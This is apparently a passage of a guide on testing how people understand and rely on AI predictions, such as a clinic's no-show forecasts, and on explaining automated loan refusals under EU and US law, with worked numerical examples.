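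Testing users on several kinds of input is worthwhile, because they may understand some better than others. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people practised predicting an AI system's decisions and then took a test. They did markedly better in the test than in practice when the inputs were categories, but hardly improved when the inputs were continuous quantities. A receptionist may therefore quickly learn how "first visit" affects the forecast but never work out how "booked eleven weeks ago" affects it.

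The tester should ask the first question before showing any possible answers, since a list of options can reveal the right one. The tester should also ask users what the lowest and highest figures on the screen are likely to be. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* reports that people who saw a risk score for a heart rhythm disorder didn't know whether a score of 0 or 100 was possible. One said, "There are a lot of questions about what 12 means." The interviewers had to explain that real scores started at about 3 or 4.

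A small test can reveal a common misreading but can't measure how common it is. If 30% of users share a misreading, the chance that none of eight participants has it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If only 10% share it, the chance is 43%.

Asking users whether they understand the output is no substitute for testing them on it. *Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching* describes a survey in which people read short reports on a hospital's death rate and judged how the hospital was performing. Some reports compared the hospital's patients with similar patients treated elsewhere (template matching), and others used a regression model. Respondents interpreted 81.8% of the matching reports correctly, compared with 56.5% of the regression reports. People who rated their own statistical knowledge highly, or felt confident in their reading, were no more likely to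 be right.

Most of the mistakes were about hospitals with average mortality. With the regression reports, respondents were right in 33 of 37 cases when mortality was below average but in only 12 of 38 when it was average. A test that used only hospitals with unusual mortality would have missed this problem. The clinic should include patients at 8% and 12% in its test, as well as patients at 70%.

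### Counting reliance in a yes-or-no decision

A receptionist can pass this test and still follow the model when she shouldn't. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which explanations improved people's understanding without changing their reliance, so the team has to measure reliance separately.

Suppose the team picks 100 past bookings, half of them missed, and asks several receptionists to say whether each patient attended. The screen shows the model's label, "will miss" or "will attend", which is right in 80 cases. On average, the receptionists follow the label in 76 of those 80 cases and in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. They correct the other five errors, a recovery rate of 25%. Their final decisions are therefore right in 76 + 5 = 81 of the 100 cases, a joint accuracy of 81%.

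They agree with the model in 76 + 15 = 91 cases. Very different groups could produce the same figure, so we can't infer healthy cooperation with a good model from it alone.

| Group | Right labels followed (of 80) | Wrong labels followed (of 20) | Agreement | Recovery rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionists | 76 | 15 | 91% | 25% | 81% |
| Users who override only wrong labels | 80 | 11 | 91% | 45% | 89% |
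| Users who override only right labels | 71 | 20 | 91% | 0% | 71% |

Most of the agreement comes from the 80 cases where the model is right. The receptionists beat the model by only one percentage point, a small gain for checking 100 labels. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people given written explanations followed 84% of the right answers but recovered from only 16% of the wrong ones.

Even the 15 wrong labels may overstate the model's influence. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't distinguish people who rely on an AI from people who had already reached the same answer. If the receptionists first answer without the label, the team can separate the two. Suppose they are right in 67 cases on their own, and these are the details:

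- **Where the label is wrong (20 cases):** They had already made the same mistake in nine. They had the right answer in the other 11, kept it in five and gave it up in six.
- **Where the label is right (80 cases):** They had the right answer in 56 and kept it. They had the wrong answer in 24 and switched to the right one in 20.

The model therefore caused six of the 15 errors and corrected 20 others. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses similar measures, including how often people keep their own right answer despite wrong advice. Here they did so in 5 of 11 cases, or 45%.

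Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's can itself make them more careful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an alternative for studies in which one group works without AI. If 60% of that group give an answer that differs from a wrong label, but only 40% of the people who see the label do, then seeing the label changed the answers of a third of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with it (20 of every 60).

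The unaided group also shows whether the model worsens people's answers on cases they find easy. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults tell apart similar-looking animals and judge which of two crowds was larger. People followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right alone. Information about the model's design, training data, performance and individual predictions made them follow both right and wrong recommendations more often. It therefore helps to include easy cases that the model labels wrongly in the test.

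### Learning where a model fails

The receptionists could recover from more errors if the errors had a pattern. When the AI's errors followed a simple rule, workers in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game learned where it failed. In some conditions, however, the researchers made the rule less reliable.

When the AI erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others, more workers made the best choice as the rounds went on. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the rest, the share making the best choice stayed near 50%. Workers could still do well by accepting the AI's verdict on objects outside the rule, because it was right about 85% of them and accepting was worthwhile above 80%. But mistakes on those objects gave workers a reason to doubt a rule that was mostly right.

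A team can take this into account when it chooses between models. Suppose 12 of the clinic model's 20 errors concern new patients, and it labels only four other new patients correctly. A receptionist who reverses its label for all 16 gains 12 right answers and loses four, which raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. A rival model with 84% accuracy but no visible pattern in its errors would leave her at 84% unless she had information of her own, so she would do better with the less accurate model.

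Updates can invalidate what users have learned about a model's errors. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which a more accurate model lowered a team's performance because it made errors on cases where users had learned to trust it. If an update makes the clinic's model accurate for new patients but worse for patients over 70, a receptionist who keeps reversing the label for new patients will mostly be changing correct labels to wrong ones. The team should repeat the question about likely errors after every update, and count the new errors separately from the total.

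### How much error users will accept

Users may understand a model's errors and still not accept them. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presents a survey that a team can use before it builds anything. The survey describes an application and gives its errors as counts. A version for the clinic might read: "Ten patients missed their appointments. The system flagged eight of them and overlooked two. It also flagged two patients who came." People then rate how acceptable they find that accuracy on a seven-point scale.

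Kay and colleagues varied recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of alerts that are right). Each application had 16 combinations, with both measures ranging from 50% to 100%. To predict which combinations people would accept, the researchers combined precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score, *P*^α × *R*^(1−α). The weight α runs from 0, if people care only about recall, to 1, if they care only about precision.

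One application was a home alarm that recognizes members of the household and reacts to strangers. One version texted the owner, and another called the police. People who rated both versions gave precision a weight of 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call.

| Alarm | Precision | Recall | Score if it sends a text | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every intruder, but half its alerts are false | 50% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
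| Never gives a false alert, but misses half the intruders | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The first alarm is more acceptable for sending text messages and the second for calling the police, although both have the same F1 score, 0.67. F1 is a common measure that weights precision and recall equally. The developers therefore need to know what a classifier will trigger before they can decide whether it is good enough. The clinic's staff might accept far more false flags if each one leads to a reminder text than if each one leads to double-booking the slot.

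Only 50 people took part, and some didn't finish. In a second study, 22 people rated both the rain forecasts they used and imaginary ones of varying accuracy. The model's predictions of their ratings of the real forecasts were off by 0.93 points on average, but always guessing the middle rating would have been off by only 1.09. People also found the real forecasts more acceptable than their answers about imaginary ones suggested. The survey is therefore more useful for finding out which kind of error bothers people than for setting a minimum accuracy. Even if users find a system's errors acceptable, the system may not improve their decisions.

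### Comparing forms of output

A team choosing between task types can best test them by showing comparable groups of users the same cases, with a different form of output for each group. Few studies have done this. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found many with categorical predictions and many with numerical ones, but called uncertainty information for numerical predictions under-explored. In 2026, Kovach and colleagues still listed as future work a comparison of the phrase "more likely" with an explicit recommendation, a calibrated probability and a confidence interval.

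A team shouldn't assume that a richer output is better. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* compared three displays, with 300 responses for each. The specialists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of responses without AI, 75% when they saw an AI diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw the AI's segmentation, a map of the structures in the image. The drop from 81% to 75% lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded three cases of one condition. The further drop to 68% was clearer (p = 0.011). All the AI outputs were ambiguous, so the study doesn't show how the same displays affect diagnoses when the outputs are unambiguous.

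Preferences are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *EUCA* (2021) asked members of the public about different ways of presenting AI output, and some preferred a range of house prices to a single price. One participant became more confident after seeing a narrow range because they thought it meant the model had enough data. But a range can also be narrow because it is built to contain the true value only half the time. Other participants needed the researchers to explain what "uncertainty" meant.

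### When a wrong answer isn't a mistake

All these tests count how often users are wrong. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that many experiments can't show that users decided badly, because the experimenters didn't give them enough information to know what a good decision was.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish a bad outcome from a bad decision. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry day may have decided well, given the forecast. The researchers therefore compare participants with an imaginary rational agent who sees exactly what the participants see, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected score. If even she couldn't work out the best choice, the experiment has no standard for calling anyone biased.

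The clinic's reliance test has this problem if the team forgets to mention that half of the 100 bookings were missed. Suppose the model correctly labels 80% of missed appointments and 80% of kept ones. In the test, a patient labelled "will miss" has an 80% chance of having missed the appointment. At work, where one appointment in ten is missed, that chance is only 31% (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). A receptionist who relies on her experience at work will reject many correct "will miss" labels, and the team will record under-reliance even though her reasoning was sound given what she had been told.

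She also needs to know how the team will score her. In one of the paper's examples, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Gain $0.50 | Lose $1.00 |
| Don't book | Lose $0.50 | Gain $0.80 |

If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5*q* dollars on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is better only when *q* is below about 36%. If both kinds of error cost the same, booking is better when *q* is below 50%. At a 40% risk, booking is therefore wrong under the first set of payoffs but right under the second, so participants who have to guess the payoffs can't be blamed for guessing wrong.

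Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their framework applied to 39, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. In at least 25, the researchers scored participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay.

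Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experimenter leaves information out because real users bring their own knowledge, the experiment also measures how closely people's prior beliefs match the researcher's data, and can't separate this from how well they use the output. The researchers suggest collecting people's predictions first and treating these as part of the available information. They also accept that a randomized experiment can show that one display leads to more accurate decisions than another, even if it can't show that anybody decided badly.

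This changes how the team should interpret the recovery rate of 25%. If nothing on the screen or in the receptionists' experience distinguishes the 20 wrong labels from the rest, the receptionists do best by following all 100, and a recovery rate of zero is not a failure. If "first visit" appears beside the new patients, and practice cases have shown that the model is usually wrong about them, the highest accuracy the receptionists can reach using that clue is 88%. Their 81% should then be compared with 88% rather than 100%, which makes the shortfall seven points instead of 19.

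### What the test must specify

Before the team gives the reliance test, it should write down the following and tell users everything except the benchmark.

- **Outcomes and options.** The patient attended or missed the appointment, and the user answers "attended" or "missed".
- **Scoring.** A right answer earns a point and a wrong one earns nothing, or the two errors have different costs, as they do at work. The team uses the same rule in its analysis.
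- **Information.** Half the bookings were missed, and the model is right in 80% of each kind. A set of practice cases with known outcomes shows users how it does on new patients.
- **Benchmark.** The team calculates the best score that somebody could get with this information, and the best score without the model. Here these are 88% and, with no other clues, 50%.

If users state a probability, the scoring rule has to reward honesty. Suppose a receptionist believes a patient has a 30% chance of missing an appointment. The team scores a missed appointment as 100% and an attended one as 0%, and penalizes her by the distance between her answer and the outcome. Answering 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 points, while answering 0% gives only 30, so she does best by giving an answer she doesn't believe. If the penalty is the square of the distance, her best answer is 30%.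 Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Asking for both a probability and a decision also helps the team find out what went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. At the clinic, the receptionist may start with the wrong idea of how many patients miss appointments, misread the output, adjust her belief too much or too little after seeing it, or choose the wrong action for what she believes. If she puts the risk at 30% and still doesn't phone, she has understood the forecast and needs to see the 20% rule rather than a clearer explanation of the percentage.

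### Signs of a mismatch after release

Users' habits change once a system is part of their work, so the team should keep looking at the system's records. Each of the following signs gives the team something to ask users about, though none proves a mismatch.

**Hardly anyone overrides the model.** This is fine if the model is almost always right. But if it is wrong in a fifth of yes-or-no cases and staff override 1% of its answers, they catch at most one in 20 of its errors. Staff may be unable to spot the errors, in which case the screen should show what the model is missing. Or they may be afraid to disagree, like the Allegheny workers who sensed an unspoken limit on overrides, in which case managers should stop treating overrides as a fault.

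If users override nearly every prediction, the model may be predicting something they don't need to know, or its threshold may suit someone who weighs errors differently. The team should read the reasons users give for overriding and compare their decisions with the outcomes. If the users are usually right, the team should change the target or move the threshold. If the model is usually right, the team can show users that record and let them adjust its forecasts.

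**Decisions bunch at the threshold.** Suppose the receptionist has changed 41 forecasts near the threshold, and 38 of her new figures are between 20% and 22%. She has probably decided whom to phone and then typed whatever figure puts that patient on the list. A button for adding a patient directly would let her do this without distorting the record of her estimates. A jump in calls at 20% isn't a problem at the clinic, because the rule produces it. But if doctors are supposed to weigh a score against other evidence, and they treat almost everyone just above a threshold and almost no one just below it, they are probably using the score as a category. Showing them the probability and the strongest evidence on each side might help.

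**Users invent their own rules for interpreting the output.** A note stuck to the monitor might read "halve it" or "over 40 means no-show". The team should test the rule against past outcomes. If halving the figures makes them accurate, the model needs recalibrating. If the rule is wrong, the screen should show how many patients in 100 with that figure miss their appointments.

Different users can need different outputs. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, doctors said the risk scores from a system for spotting deteriorating patients felt arbitrary, and they preferred the probability of a specific event. Nurses cared more about how they should respond to each score. A hospital could use the same model to give doctors a probability and nurses a recommended action.

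**Users dismiss alerts unread.** If staff close most alerts within two seconds, they have probably learned that the alerts seldom matter, as nurses might with sepsis alerts that are mostly false. The hospital can raise the threshold, combine repeated alerts or send them only to someone who can act. It should first check what happened to the patients whose alerts staff dismissed, because the change could also remove useful warnings. In that study, one doctor and two nurses thought nurses had too little discretion over how to respond, which led to many unnecessary actions, while three other doctors warned against changing the criteria for calling the emergency team just because alerts were repetitive.

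## Explaining a decision to the person it is about

The people an output describes need different information from the people who act on it. A loan officer sees hundreds of scores and has to judge how much to rely on each one. An applicant sees one decision and has to choose whether to accept it, correct a mistake, challenge it, or change something and apply again. She needs to know what the lender decided, who or what made the decision, why, and what could change it.

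She can also check things that the loan officer can't, such as whether a debt listed in her file is hers. But she can't tell whether the model is generally accurate, because she knows only her own case.

### One refusal in three forms

Suppose a woman asks for an $8,000 loan and the lender turns her down. The lender's model gives her 580 points, and the lender requires 600. Among past applicants with 580 points, 12% defaulted within two years. (The lender and its figures are an invention.)

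| What the letter says | What she is likely to ask | What she can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "Refused" | Who decided this, and why? | The result, but no particular fact or step |
| "Your score is 580" | Out of what? What is the pass mark, and how do I gain points? | The records behind the points |
| "You have a 12% chance of default" | Default by when? Why is 12% too high, if 88 in 100 people like me repay? | The estimate and, separately, the lender's limit |

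The lender can't answer the last question from the model alone, because the limit comes from the lender's costs. Suppose the lender earns $600 if she repays and loses $5,400 on average if she defaults. At a 12% risk, it would lose $120 on average (0.88 × 600 − 0.12 × 5,400). It breaks even at 10%, which corresponds to 600 points. If her brother guarantees the loan and that cuts the average loss to $2,400, the lender gains $240 on average at the same 12% risk. A guarantor could turn the refusal into an approval without changing her score, but a letter based only on the model would leave that out.

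### Understanding without trust

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well members of the public could learn the workings of an algorithm that evaluates people. The 199 participants studied a model that sorted applicants to a US master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The model added up weighted points for 15 attributes, such as test scores.

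A control group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other four groups each used a different interface. Two interfaces showed fixed profiles, and two let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. One interface of each type also had a chart of how much each attribute contributed.

Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions hid an attribute's name and asked what would happen if its value rose from 40 to 70. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so hiding the name separated what participants had learned from what they already believed.

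| What people saw | Right answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces improved understanding, but their figures show a clear gain for only three. The fourth, which showed fixed profiles without a chart, raised scores by about half a correct answer, which could be due to chance. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, although the model was simple enough for anyone to explain using addition.

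The charts raised people's quiz scores but not their own ratings of how well they understood. Trust didn't clearly differ between the groups, though the study was too small to rule out a rise of half a point. Some participants commented that they disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, however well they understood it. One wanted to put their case to an admissions officer in person.

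An explanation can be useful even if it lowers trust, as with the weak email model that Smith-Renner and colleagues tested. For instance, it might show an applicant that the model ignores her strongest qualification.

### Explanation styles and fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compares four ways of explaining an unwelcome automated decision. For the refused loan, the four explanations might look like this.

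| Style | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|
| Input influence | "Existing debt: −30 points. Time in current job: −15. Length of credit history: +15." |
| Sensitivity | "If your debts had been $4,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." |
| Case-based | "A past applicant much like you did not repay." |
| Demographic | "We refuse 40% of applicants in your age group." |

In interviews with 19 people, one participant liked the sensitivity style, saying that a lender should reject someone but "give him alternatives". Another said that a demographic statistic "gives you nothing". Several objected to judging a person by other people's behaviour, since a similar customer may have failed to repay for reasons specific to that customer.

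The researchers then ran two online studies. In the first, 325 people each read 12 cases with one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. This time, people rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity explanations, and sometimes less fair than the other two.

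A real applicant usually gets one letter, so the first study is probably the better guide to how she would react. It suggests that a lender can't do much about a sense of unfairness by changing the style of its letters. However, the participants were judging invented people and had no loan at stake. Binns and colleagues also measured how fair a decision seemed, which is a risky goal for a lender because a persuasive letter could make an unfair process look fair. A better argument for the sensitivity style is that the applicant can act on it.

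### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, she must be able to have a human step in, give her side and contest the decision.

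*OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whom a lender turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

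The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, continue or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores.

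A team can't avoid Article 22 by having its model output "580" or "12%" instead of "refuse", because whether the article applies depends on how the recipient uses the output. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 600. At the other, loan officers read the whole file and lend to 40% of the applicants below 600. Producing the score counts as a decision when it goes to the first bank, but perhaps not when it goes to the second.

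The judgment doesn't define "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants who score below 600, but its officers would have refused 90% of them without seeing the score. The score looks decisive even though it changed few decisions. To show that its staff make the decisions, the bank would need a record of what they thought before they saw the score, and nobody knows yet whether a court would accept that.

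The National Law Review notes that the Court also left the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring. The reasoning also applies beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner immediately compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a person can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

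An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, and the value she got for each factor. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that she has a right to learn the procedure and principles the agency "actually applied", in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The agency must make clear which of her data it used and how, even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is Binns and colleagues' sensitivity style.

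The words "actually applied" mean that the lender or agency has to keep the exact score that led to the refusal and derive the explanation from it. If a language model writes the letter, the team has to check the reasons in it against the calculation.

If an agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

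A lender giving a sensitivity explanation has to choose which changes to mention. The woman with 580 points might reach 600 by owing $4,000 less or by staying longer in her job, and a letter that mentions only one of these steers her towards it. Some changes are also useless to her. In Binns and colleagues' interviews, people thought a refusal was undeserved if it depended on something the applicant couldn't control or if the suggested remedy was unrealistic.

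### EU law in late 2026

Article 22 still stands as the Court interpreted it, but the EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed restructuring the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

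The right to an explanation could weaken even if Article 22 survives, because people usually get the explanation by requesting access to their data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the Council's text would let organizations treat a request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", as when someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm.

The Commission's version could go further. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposal to past cases. In one, drivers for Uber and Ola used access requests to obtain information about automated decisions, and an Amsterdam court ruled in their favour in 2023. Under the proposal, the companies could have argued that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

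Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect the person significantly, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover the bank whose loan officers read the whole file. That bank would have to explain what part the score played, which is difficult unless it records whether the officer followed or overrode the score.

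The Act originally made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted on 29 June postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that the right makes little sense while the rules for those systems are on hold. The lender would be safer preparing for requests under Article 86 now.

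### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The duty applies whether a person or a program decides, so American applicants don't have to show that a decision was automated. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so a lender that wrote only "Your score is 580" would break the rule. If the score came from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the score.

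The lender therefore needs a score that it can break down into reasons. Suppose the woman's 580 points come from four factors.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 200 | 195 | 215 |
| Debt relative to income | 120 | 150 | 140 |
| Time in current job | 90 | 105 | 95 |
| Length of credit history | 170 | 155 | 195 |
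| Total | 580 | 605 | 645 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she fell furthest behind on debt (30 points) and time in her job (15). Compared with all applicants, she fell furthest behind on length of credit history (25 points) and debt (20). The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give her different reasons. Reasons based on the first comparison might lead her to stay in her job for another year before reapplying, while reasons based on the second might lead her to keep an old credit card open.

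The first comparison is more useful to her because it uses people who got the loan by a small margin. But Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her or how much would have to change. The lender may send a letter that lists only "debt relative to income", which wouldn't tell her that $4,000 would have made the difference. With a more complex model, the lender can't read the reasons off a table like this one. It has to estimate each factor's contribution, and different estimation methods can produce different reasons.

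### A letter for the applicant

A lender could answer the applicant's four questions in a letter like this.

| Part of the letter | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | We can't offer you the $8,000 loan you applied for. |
| Who decided | Our software refused the application because your score was below 600. No member of staff has reviewed it. |
| Main reasons | You scored 580. You lost the most points for your debts relative to your income and the time in your current job, compared with applicants who just passed. |
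| Information used | Debts of $14,000, from a credit agency; five months in your current job, from your application. |
| What could change it | With debts of $10,000, you would have scored 600 and we would have approved the loan. We would also reconsider if somebody guaranteed it. |
| What you can do | Tell us if any of this is wrong, or ask a member of staff to review the decision. |

The letter leaves out the 12% because the applicant can't check it and may take it as a judgment of her character. If she asks for it, the lender should explain it as a share of past applicants: "Of 100 past applicants with your score, about 12 defaulted within two years."

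A reviewer who sees only the number 580 will probably refuse the loan again. She also needs the applicant's corrections, the evidence behind the score and the authority to approve the loan. Before the lender sends such letters, it should ask a few past applicants to read one and say what they would do next. If they say they would wait a year and try again, the lender hasn't made it clear that paying off $4,000 of debt would be enough.
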